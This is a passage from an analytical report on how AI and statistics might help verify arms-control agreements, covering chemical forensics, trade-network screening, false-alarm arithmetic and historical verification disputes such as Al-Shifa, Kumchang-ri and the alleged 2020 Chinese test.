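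Another risk is that when there are far more measurements than samples, some measurements can appear to identify the production method by chance. Suppose a model has to separate four batches from four others, using 714 measurements that have nothing to do with the production method. Each measurement has a 1 in 35 chance of splitting the two groups perfectly by luck, so about 20 would look like ideal markers. Tests on separately made batches, like the nine from two years later, can expose such flukes.

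Small reference collections also limit how much a match can prove. Datasets on chemical warfare agents may contain only tens of samples, according to the OPCW, while those in fields such as drug forensics can contain hundreds or thousands. If a laboratory compares a sample with 30 unrelated batches and none looks similar, the rate of coincidental matches could still be nearly 10%, so a match might multiply the odds of a common source by only about ten.

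A larger blind test, the Icarus exercise, began in 2024 and was due to finish in 2026. It gave 14 laboratories 19 unknown samples to see whether they could match samples from the same source. Some samples were a stand-in for a chemical agent, and others were the stand-in's ingredients. The organisers kept their own team separate from the analysts. They also planned to compare each laboratory's answers with a joint answer from all 14, which should show how much pooling the data helps.

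The OPCW funded four further projects in 2025 through its AI Research Challenge:

- The University of Alberta predicted how toxic chemicals, including ones that laboratories have never measured, would appear to laboratory instruments.
- The Korea Military Academy predicted the properties of known and new nerve agents.
- TNO, a Dutch research organisation, worked on identifying listed chemicals automatically by combining data from several instruments.
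- Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory compared open-source AI models with conventional statistics for matching chemical profiles.

Predicted readings could fill a gap in the OPCW's database, which covers 10,720 chemicals but has only 35 entries from the type of high-resolution instrument that Höjer Holmgren's team used. The advisers want predicted entries clearly labelled, since a wrong prediction could lead to a wrong identification. They also warn that an adversary could design a dangerous chemical that software would misclassify as harmless.

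The OPCW's short descriptions of the four projects give no error rates. The British comparison may be the most useful, because it tests whether AI improves on simpler methods. With so little data, a simple model may do just as well, and an investigator can more easily explain its result to a sceptical government.

### Turning trade records into a network

A weapons programme that cannot make everything it needs has to buy abroad, often through front companies. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan's smuggling network, which had sent them through Dubai. The connections between the companies in such a deal may look unusual even when each document looks ordinary.

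Shipping records typically name the sender, the recipient, the goods and the ports, and company registers list directors and addresses. Software can combine these records into a network that links companies, people and addresses, for example when one company has shipped goods to another or a person is a director of a company. *Signatures of Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, an early US study, similarly defined a network as people or companies that exchange specific items, and examined whether software could find such networks in large, noisy datasets. The software also has to recognise different spellings of the same name. If it merges two companies by mistake, it could attribute a smuggler's past shipments to an innocent importer.

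A model can then score each company on its age, its purchases, its trading partners and how closely it is connected to known suppliers of weapons programmes. For example, a company might have registered two months ago, import specialised pumps and share an address with a firm under sanctions. None of this is illegal, but an analyst would want to examine that company before an established brewery that buys similar pumps. The model ranks the companies by score, and analysts start at the top.

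Nelson (2021) points out in *Improving Strategic Trade Detection and Classification through Machine Learning* that many controlled items are dual use, so the goods themselves often give little indication of their intended use. Customs codes are also usually broader than the categories on export-control lists, so a controlled pump and an ordinary one may have the same code. Better product descriptions would help, but smugglers can write misleading ones.

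Because few smugglers are known, some models learn only what normal trade looks like. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) applied this approach to UN statistics for 2020–2022, using software to group similar trade patterns and flag large deviations. The study treats the flags as signs of statistical risk, not confirmation of illegal trade. UN statistics give totals by country and product, so they can direct attention to a trade route but cannot identify the company behind it.

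NTI and C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, tried something similar with company-level records in a two-year pilot, which C4ADS's *Signals in the Noise* (2021) describes. They trained a deep-learning model on the trade records of companies with no known connection to nuclear weapons programmes, and it flagged other shipments that might be connected to such programmes. Experts then examined these shipments, and their work led the US Commerce Department to add four entities to its list of foreign parties subject to trade restrictions, according to Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation*.

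### What a good test looks like

The four listings are evidence that the model found useful leads. Judging how well it detects violations also requires knowing its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and its recall (the share of all violations that it flags). Recall is very hard to measure for nuclear procurement because nobody has a complete list of violations.

Ordinary customs fraud allows a better test because officers can open the containers. Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) developed a model called DATE with the World Customs Organization and tested it on five years of Nigerian import records. The fraud cases used in the test came from customs officers' findings. Nigeria physically examined most of its imports, so its officers also found fraud that nobody had suspected.

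About 2.24% of the test shipments were fraudulent. Of the 1% that DATE rated riskiest, 92.7% were fraudulent. At those rates, inspecting the riskiest 1,000 shipments in a batch of 100,000 would catch 927 of 2,240 frauds, a recall of about 41%. In the test, the frauds DATE found accounted for 49.3% of the revenue at stake, because the model also prioritized the most valuable ones.

These results probably do not carry over to weapons procurement. The fraud was mostly undervaluation to save duty, which is common and shows up in the price. A procurement network may make only a few relevant shipments a year, and it can afford to pay the full duty.

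### Learning only from those who were caught

A model that learns from known procurement networks sees only the ones that someone caught. If the authorities never wrongly list an innocent company, then for companies with a given set of features, x,

P(caught | x) = P(violation | x) × P(caught | violation, x)

Analysts want to know how likely a company is to be a violator, but a model trained on past cases estimates how likely it is to be a violator and get caught. As a result, the model can rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose 10% of the companies using one port are violators and customs catches half of them, while 20% of those using another port are violators and customs catches one in twenty. The model would give the first group a score of 5% and the second a score of 1%, although violators are twice as common in the second.

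Testing the model on other caught cases does not reveal the problem. Suppose the authorities have caught a fifth of all networks, and the model flags 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. Its recall would appear to be 90% but would actually be 34%. Its precision may look worse than it is, because an undiscovered smuggler counts as a false alarm until someone investigates. And if customs officers inspect only what the model flags, the next round of training cases will resemble the last.

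NTI and C4ADS trained their model on normal trade, so they didn't need data on known smugglers. But some companies with "no known connection" to a weapons programme may have an undiscovered one, and the model would then learn to treat their behaviour as normal. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, also warns in Physics Today that smugglers who know about the technique could change their behaviour to disguise the signals it relies on.

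Inspecting some shipments at random could help catch smugglers whom neither the officers nor the model suspected. Developers could also test their models on programmes that came to light in other ways. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 and told inspectors about its suppliers, and inspectors in Iraq reconstructed many purchases after the 1991 war. Those records include deals that customs had missed. If a model trained only on earlier seizures ranked these suppliers near the top, it would deserve more confidence, although two old programmes cannot represent every possible one.

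As with tracing DNA to a laboratory, a model used in chemical forensics may not have the right answer among its options. The reference samples come from programmes that investigators have already sampled or from chemists' own batches, and a state might use an unfamiliar production method. Developers should therefore include "none of these" as an option and test the model on production methods that they left out of its training data.

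### Enforcement and access to records

Investigators already use trade analysis to enforce export controls. In a text carried by OODA Loop, C4ADS reported that its methods for tracing Chinese weapons trade had supported more than ten US and international law enforcement actions in a year. It also identified 281 previously unreported shipments in trade between a Chinese state-owned conglomerate and companies supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. Some related tools use machine learning. Gunn's *Using Machine Learning to Tackle Arms Proliferation In Russian Trade Data* describes a model for finding Russian companies that ship to foreign militaries or act for state arms firms. One early project in Schörnig's survey trained AI to recognise small arms in X-ray images of shipping containers.

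Schörnig also notes that export control is technically not verification. Customs services check whether an exporter or importer broke the law, while verifiers check whether a state broke its treaty obligations. Pakistan, for instance, smuggled in equipment for its nuclear programme, but it had never joined the treaty that bans most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Even strong evidence against a company may therefore not be enough to show that a government broke a treaty.

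Access to the records varies greatly. In the United States, data companies can obtain many sea-cargo manifests and sell the contents, although importers can ask the government to withhold their names. Many other countries keep shipment records confidential. In Europe, ownership records have become harder to obtain since 2022, when the EU's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' real owners. Customs and licensing officers can see much more, but mainly for their own country, and a smuggling network may deliberately spread its purchases across several countries.

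The OPCW receives declarations from many countries but has to keep much of their content confidential, such as how much of each chemical a particular state produces. Its analysts work on computers isolated from outside networks, so they could not upload declarations to a commercial AI service. They could instead bring purchased shipping records into the isolated system and compare them with the declarations there. Members might still object if the OPCW questioned them about records they had not supplied.

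## How often would the system be wrong, and what do its errors cost?

Most AI tools for verification give people a list of suspicious sites, tremors or companies to check. When violations are rare, nearly every entry can be a false alarm even if the tool is very accurate. How much this matters depends on what people do with the list. An analyst can check a hundred harmless buildings in a few weeks, but a government cannot undo the bombing of a harmless factory.

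### Five violations among 10,000 sites

Suppose an AI system examines 10,000 industrial sites, 5 of which are in violation. The system catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites. On average, it will flag 4.75 of the 5 violators and about 100 of the 9,995 innocent sites, so only about 1 in 22 alarms, or less than 5%, will be real. A minister who hears that the system catches 95% of violations could easily think that each alarm is 95% likely to be real.

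Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the alarm, the odds that a given site is in violation are about 1 to 2,000. An alarm is 95 times as likely at a violating site as at an innocent one, so it raises the odds to 95 to 2,000, or about 1 to 21. The alarm is strong evidence, but violations are so rare that a flagged site is still probably innocent.

The inspecting party can then check the 105 sites in another way, perhaps with sharper images or trade records. Suppose this second check confirms 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. About 4.3 violations and 2 innocent sites remain, so 68% of the remaining alarms are real. But the second check also discards some real violations, so the two checks together miss nearly 15% of violations, compared with 5% for the first alone.

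The 68% figure holds only if the two checks make independent errors. If half the false alarms came from places that would fool either check, such as pesticide plants with high fences and unusual ventilation, the second check would wrongly flag all 50 of those sites, along with one of the others. Only about 8% of the remaining alarms would then be real.

| Stage | Violations still on the list | Innocent sites still on the list | Share of the list that is real |
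|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
| After the first check | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| After a second check with independent errors | 4.3 | 2 | 68% |
| After a second check that half the false alarms also fool | 4.3 | 51 | 8% |

A second AI model trained on the same pictures as the first may therefore add very little, even if it does well when tested alone.

Even if developers measured a system's error rates perfectly, they could not say how likely an alarm is to be real, because that also depends on the number of violations, which nobody knows. With 50 violations among the 10,000 sites, 32% of the first system's alarms would be real. With one violation, about 1% would be, and with none, every alarm would be false.

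Repeated scanning adds to the workload. If the system examined every site weekly and made new mistakes each time, it would produce about 5,200 false alarms a year. In practice it would often flag the same odd buildings again, and analysts could mark them as explained. But a state might later use one of these buildings for something else, so analysts would have to recheck some of them occasionally.

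### Where to set the threshold

A system like this usually gives each site a score and flags those above a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed violations. The table shows this trade-off for the same 10,000 sites, assuming that the scores of innocent and violating sites follow bell curves of equal width.

| Innocent sites flagged | Violations caught | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
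|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 500 | 4.95 | 1% |
| 1% | 95% | 100 | 4.75 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 10 | 4.05 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1 | 3.0 | 75% |

The best threshold depends on what follows an alarm. If *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* is the cost of ignoring a real violation, acting makes sense when

probability that the alarm is real > F / (F + M)

The system needs a low threshold for sending a site to an analyst and a much higher one for a public accusation or a military strike. If missing a violation is 1,000 times as bad as wasting an analyst's day, the analyst should look at any site with more than a 0.1% chance of a violation. If a wrongful public accusation does a quarter as much damage as a missed violation, a government should be at least 20% sure before making one. A mistaken military strike may be as bad as a missed violation or worse, which would raise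 the threshold to at least 50%.

Lowering the detection threshold in seismic monitoring can give analysts many more events to explain. The study *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* searched three days of data from western China with the sensitive waveform-matching method. The software produced 30 candidate events in an area where the test-ban network's reviewed bulletin listed one. Twenty of them fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. Universal Time, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst had yet reviewed the 30 candidates. At that rate, the region would produce more than 3,600 candidates a year. A secret test could be among them, but analysts would also have to explain the other events.

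### A tremor, a factory, a tunnel and a war

Governments have acted on weak signals of this kind for decades without AI. On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. Russia was active at the test site that month. CIA analysts initially told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. The US government questioned Russia, which denied the accusation and demanded an apology.

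The tremor was easy to locate. Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University, wrote in *Nature* that the prototype of today's test-ban data centre located it automatically about an hour later. It was under the Kara Sea, where the water is about 400 metres deep and nobody could plausibly have set up a secret test. The nearest treaty station was out of order that day, but a research station in Finland had recorded the tremor and, in 1990, a Soviet nuclear test. Earthquakes and explosions send out fast compressional waves and slower shear waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. The gap was about eight seconds longer for the tremor than for the test, which put the tremor roughly 80 kilometres farther from the station than the test. Its compressional waves were also relatively weak, as in an earthquake, and an aftershock followed about four hours later.

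Even so, the US government needed more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). The CIA (1997) then announced that an outside panel agreed the event was not nuclear, but the panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The association's *Testing the CTB Regime* criticised this vagueness for making the monitoring network look worse than it was.

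The panel also agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the test site that month. Russia said that these were permitted tests without a nuclear chain reaction. The experiments and the tremor were unrelated, but a system that combines many sources could also make the mistake of linking them. If a test site is active in one week out of ten, a random earthquake has a 10% chance of coinciding with activity, so the coincidence can multiply the odds of a test by ten at most. Evidence that the tremor occurred under 400 metres of water should easily outweigh that increase.

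The United States acted much faster a year later. On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in Africa, US cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. US officials said soil from near the factory contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and they linked the owner to Osama bin Laden. The factory made a large share of Sudan's medicines. The United States published no results from a second sample and opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation. A chemist hired by the owner later found no trace of the chemical in soil from the site.

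The US sample result is still disputed, but a single positive was very little evidence to justify an irreversible act. How much it showed also depends on how many places the agents had sampled. If they had taken soil from a hundred innocent factories and the laboratory's test was wrong 1% of the time, they should have expected one false positive.

In the same year, US intelligence suspected that a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, would house a secret nuclear plant. This time the two governments negotiated a visit. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, North Korea said the tunnels were for storing food and demanded $300 million for access, but later accepted food assistance instead. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States also promised a potato-growing project and insisted the food aid was purely humanitarian.

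In May 1999, fourteen Americans spent two days walking through the tunnels, measuring and filming every underground area. They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, as the State Department explained in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). A second team found the tunnels unchanged a year later. But the department had also said that construction had not reached the stage when equipment would normally arrive, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), so the empty tunnels could not show what their builders had planned.

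In *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, Albright and Faragasso (2026) identified a bunker and firing pad about one kilometre from the tunnels, where they think North Korea tested conventional explosives for nuclear weapons. Satellite images show the site from as early as 2010, and another group had called it a missile launch site. There is still no public evidence of nuclear work in the tunnels, so the original alarm looks false, but North Korea may have done nuclear weapons work nearby. Anyone who tests an AI system on historical cases would have to decide how to label this one.

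Before the Iraq war of 2003, many weak signals seemed to confirm one another. US agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Their belief in mobile biological plants rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence, not the CIA, had interviewed. Another source who appeared to support the story was a known fabricator, but analysts had overlooked the warning about him.

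UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles either. By then, the false story told by a defector known as Curveball had helped to mislead the CIA again. Captured trailers that probably made hydrogen for balloons resembled the vehicles he had described. A false report can make later, innocent evidence look like confirmation. AI that reads finished intelligence reports would risk the same mistake unless it could tell which of them came from the same defector.

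### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state who had presented the ideas for AI in biology, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. China called the claim groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

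The public evidence for an alleged secret Chinese nuclear test is a very faint seismic signal. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from China's Lop Nur test site, about 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

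The CTBTO (2026) responded that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but these events were far weaker, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japanese research institute JIIA, notes that the positions the CTBTO published are nearly 60 kilometres apart and that both are more than 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. Locations for such weak events are rough, but two separated events do not fit easily with a single explosion at Lop Nur.

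NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce, but said an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. It concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the claim. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found nothing conclusive in images of the site. Even proof of an explosion would not show that it was nuclear, since mines in the region presumably use explosives too.

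The faint signal does not clear China, because a large underground cavity can muffle the shock of an explosion. DiNanno alleged that China used this method, called decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that decoupling in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 500-tonne explosion could look like one of 12 to 25 tonnes. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to learn how to detect such tests better, according to Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*.

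The published evidence is therefore enough to suspect that China tested a weapon, but not to conclude that it did. On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, which still requires ratification by nine countries, including China and the United States. An inspection now would come years too late to find the short-lived radioactive gases that a test leaves behind. More sensitive software could produce many more cases like this one, and governments would have no agreed way to resolve them.

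### What people miss when software helps them

People check most alarms, and the software affects how well they do it. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran experiments in which people searched images with help from an imperfect algorithm, using tasks modelled on nuclear safeguards. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work had shown that even a modest model can improve the joint performance of person and software.

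The experiments all found that imperfect models help. But Sandia National Laboratories also reports that people using a high-performing model sometimes miss subtle but important errors, and that expertise affects how they respond to a model's mistakes. A better model may not solve this problem, because people who work with software that is nearly always right get little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

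Suppose the software misses 5% of relevant events and a reviewer working alone misses 10%. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss 0.5%. But if the reviewer relies on the software and notices only 40% of the events it misses, together they miss 3%. That is still better than either alone, but six times the rate a planner would expect from multiplying the two error rates.

A tool can also distract its user from things it was not designed to find. In another Sandia experiment, described in *How to multitask when nuclear nonproliferation is on the line*, escorted people who had a map were better at identifying landmarks but less aware of the rest of their surroundings. Plant operators often escort inspectors similarly. An inspector who is busy scanning seals with a digital assistant might walk past a new pipe that neither the assistant nor the inspection plan covers.

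Inspectorates can measure how much reviewers rely on the software by putting known mistakes into its output and counting how many the reviewers correct. They could also have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the software's, at least for a sample of cases. This takes more time, but it keeps the human check partly independent. The arithmetic for combining two checks does not apply without that independence.

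### Errors that someone wants the system to make

Developers normally measure error rates on data that was not designed to fool the system. A state hiding a violation will look for the kinds of cases the system handles worst. Suppose concealment reduces the share of violations that the first system catches from 95% to 30%. It would then flag, on average, 1.5 of the 5 violations along with the usual 100 innocent sites, but it would still score 95% in tests on ordinary examples.

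Concealment takes work, which can itself leave evidence. Richards and Kim estimate that fully muffling a nuclear test of a few kilotonnes would require a cavity of more than 100,000 cubic metres. Digging it would create a lot of rubble and traffic, and the explosion would still produce signals that could justify a request for an inspection. A state that hides a laboratory in an ordinary building avoids the digging, but it still has to buy equipment, recruit specialists and keep them quiet. Verifiers should therefore look for signs of concealment as well as for the weapon itself.

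A state can also cause false alarms deliberately. If it built 100 harmless sites that looked suspicious, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 4.5% to 2.3%, and inspectors would waste visits on decoys. A third country might plant evidence to get a rival accused. The damage would be worst where alarms lead quickly to action, because the planted evidence would only have to go undetected until someone acted on it.

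Image generators can produce convincing satellite pictures of things that do not exist. An inspecting party that gets its images directly from its own satellites or a trusted company is fairly well protected, since a forger would have to break into that supply. A forger can much more easily pass off fake pictures through social media or an anonymous source. Analysts can compare a doubtful image with one that another company took of the same place on the same day. If no such image exists, they can treat the doubtful one as a tip.

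Written evidence is easier to plant. The Niger forgeries were crude, and one letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before. AI can help forgers avoid such mistakes, and it can help analysts find them. Repetition may be the greater danger for a system that reads the open web, since the system could count one false report copied on 20 websites as 20 separate clues. An adversary could also exploit any hidden faults in the model to cause errors.

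### A model of hiding against detection

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, ask whether AI will help states hide nuclear programmes faster than it helps others find them. They present their mathematical model as a way to organise the question and do not offer it as a forecast. It gives hiding a score *P* and detection a score *D*, and everything depends on the gap between them:

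gap = P − D

In 2025 *P* is 20 and *D* is 50, so detection is well ahead. *P* then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, faster or slower depending on progress in AI. *D* rises in two steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven, because governments tend to improve monitoring in bursts after a crisis. The chance that someone detects a secret attempt to build a bomb is

P(detected) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

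If hiding and detection are level, the chance of detecting an attempt is 55%. If hiding is far ahead, the chance falls to 10% rather than zero, because some attempts will still come to light by luck or through an informant. Allison and Herzog assume one attempt every 20 years on average and add up the undetected attempts over a decade. They also test a "moonshot", a programme of three large, early upgrades that raises *D* to 82 and makes the chance of detection respond more sharply to the gap between detection and hiding.

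| How fast hiding improves at first | Expected undetected attempts in ten years, with ordinary upgrades | With the moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Doubles every 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

In another version, up to four times as many states try to build a bomb once hiding is far ahead of detection. The case with the fastest AI progress then reaches 1.44 undetected attempts, or 0.90 with the moonshot. Allison and Herzog conclude that early spending on detection works well if AI progress is slow or moderate. If progress is very fast, they think governments should put more effort into controlling the technology and giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

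The result for very fast progress follows almost directly from the ceilings. Hiding can reach 120 and detection only 82, so hiding must overtake detection if it grows quickly enough. At the fastest pace, this happens after about 13 months with ordinary upgrades and about 17 months with the moonshot, a delay of only four months. If detection instead followed the same fast curve from its starting score of 50, the expected number of undetected attempts would fall from 0.40 to about 0.13.

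Allison and Herzog have good reason to expect detection to improve slowly, since inspectorates are short of money and have to validate new tools. NET-VISA, for example, took 16 years to become the standard. But satellite companies launch better sensors without waiting for a crisis, and general AI models help analysts as well as smugglers. The hiding score also combines designing a weapon with concealing its production, though AI advice on warhead design would not by itself make an enrichment plant smaller or its purchases less visible.

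Two of Allison and Herzog's claims do not match their own formula. They chose the slope of the detection curve to match the IAEA's target of roughly 90% detection, but at the model's starting gap the formula gives more than 99.99%. It gives 90% only when detection leads hiding by about 5 points. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases. Under their formula, this change lowers the chance of escaping detection from 90% to 85% once hiding is far ahead, which cuts the risk by only about 6%.

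The model also gives each attempt a single chance of detection, whereas a real programme takes years. A five-year programme with a 10% chance of detection each year would have a 41% chance of being detected overall. But Allison and Herzog base the rate of attempts partly on programmes that have come to light. If others stayed secret, the true rate is higher. Models trained on smugglers whom customs caught have the same problem.

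For a verifier, the model's most important omission is false alarms. In the model, more sensitive detection has no downside. But a system that monitored the roughly ten states Allison and Herzog consider technically capable of a secret programme, and raised one false alarm per state every 20 years, would produce ten false alarms for every real attempt. The model supports improving detection early, but it can't be used to decide how sensitive detectors should be or how governments should treat an alarm.

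### Checking an alarm before acting on it

Digital signatures reveal whether data was altered on its way to the verifier. A sensor computes a short code from each picture or reading and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing even one pixel makes the check fail. Stations in the test-ban network already sign their data. A valid signature shows which device produced the data and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the scene was genuine. Someone could still move a camera or put a picture in front of it, so inspectors also have to seal the device and visit it occasionally.

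Independent sources help most when no single innocent cause can produce a false alarm in all of them. An earthquake, for example, may cause a false alarm in a seismometer but not in a detector of radioactive particles. Engineers can measure independence by running two checks on sites that people have already examined and counting how often both are wrong about the same site. In the example of 10,000 sites, if checks that wrongly flag 1% and 2% of sites are independent, they should both flag about 2 innocent ones. If they both flag 50, the second check is largely repeating the first. For written evidence, analysts should trace each claim to its earliest source and count those sources instead of the articles that repeat them.

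The inspecting party can then ask the state for an explanation before accusing it. Even if only 1 alarm in 22 is real, 105 questions are manageable, and most innocent sites will have records that answer them. The state's answer is also new evidence, because a false explanation may contradict shipping papers or satellite images. Kumchang-ri shows that asking for an explanation can work even between enemies, though the visit took months to arrange and North Korea received food in return.

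Asking a question has the drawback of warning a cheating state to clean up. The inspecting party can reduce this risk by saving satellite images and other records before it asks, so that it can recognise a sudden demolition or a new floor. Removing all the evidence is also difficult. In 2003 Iran kept IAEA inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months while it renovated the building. When the inspectors took samples that August, they still found particles of enriched uranium. A biological laboratory might be easier to clean, since disinfectant destroys microbes but not uranium.

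## Why would states refuse AI verification?

Some states refuse inspectors because they have something to hide, as Iran did at the Kalaye workshop, but states that are complying with an agreement refuse them too. They fear that inspections will expose unrelated secrets, or that the inspectorate will turn into an intelligence service. AI strengthens both fears because it can find more in the same evidence. It also raises newer fears that an accused state may be unable to contest a finding nobody can explain, and that a foreign supplier may withdraw the AI.

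### Secrets that inspections expose

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed UN inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The inspectors wanted to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. They also wanted to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes but also ran Saddam's personal security. The United States was trying to bring about his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

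High-level US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. If 90% of guilty governments and 60% of innocent ones would keep inspectors out of a leader's home, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5. An AI system that treated every refusal as strong evidence of guilt would repeat the officials' mistake.

Coe and Vaynman turn this problem into a mathematical model in which one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. An agreement has to meet two conditions. The first is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the condition is

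[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects a round that fails. *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheater is if it arms successfully than if it is punished, and *k* is the cost of the round. In the model, other states always learn of a success, because a newly armed state wants them to know about its power.

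If *S* is 10, *G* is 60, *k* is 0.5 and a round of arming succeeds 5% of the time, the monitoring state needs at least a 21% chance of detecting each failed round. If arming succeeds 10% of the time, the minimum rises to 50%. A state that could build a weapon quickly therefore has to accept closer monitoring.

The second condition is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces. This puts an upper limit on access. If reassurance requires more access than that, no agreement can work, even when both states would prefer one to an arms race.

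A state may refuse verification to hide a weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and ministers worried that if this came out, France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers limited battleships between the world wars because spies could count them in the shipyards, but they never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies.

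In the early 1980s the United States asked the Soviet Union for inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", but later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave inspectors much narrower access. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

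These cases are good evidence that the trade-off between transparency and security is common. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, although this figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. A government that is hiding weapons can also cite security as its reason for refusing. One way to test that claim is to offer a check that protects the secret, as the missile sensor did. If the government rejects every such offer, its claim becomes less credible.

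### Whether AI makes inspections less intrusive

AI could ease the trade-off by giving inspectors more assurance from less access, but it could also make the trade-off worse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that analysis good enough to detect a violation can also reveal other information from the same data. The inspected state also has to worry about future software, because its rival can store the data and analyse it again.

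On a scale of access from 0 to 10, an inspecting party might need level 6 to be confident without AI, while the inspected state will accept no more than level 5. If AI lowers the level the inspecting party needs to 4, an agreement becomes possible. But the inspected state may expect the same software to work out from pictures of its missile bases which units are short of crews or spare parts. If the state lowers its limit to 3 in response, an agreement is impossible again.

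Technology helps most when the inspecting party can use it without the other side's permission. Coe and Vaynman found that talks on freezing US and Soviet missile forces failed in 1964, while similar talks succeeded in 1972 because each side could by then count the other's missiles by satellite. Similarly, Russia can refuse to open its silo doors, but it cannot stop the United States from running AI on American satellite images.

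Even with good instruments, governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

### Dual-use technology and the 2001 protocol

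Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* considers how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is deeply embedded, a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty. A missile silo is easy to tell apart from civilian structures and is separate from civilian industry. Biotechnology has both problems, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the plant around it may contain valuable trade secrets.

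The United States made much the same argument when it rejected the BWC verification protocol on 25 July 2001, after six and a half years of negotiation. In a speech printed in full in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001), Ambassador Donald Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, which changed too often for any list to stay complete. He said inspectors would visit a nearly random sample of the listed ones, mostly in countries with large biotechnology industries and little reason to cheat. US officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give reliable answers.

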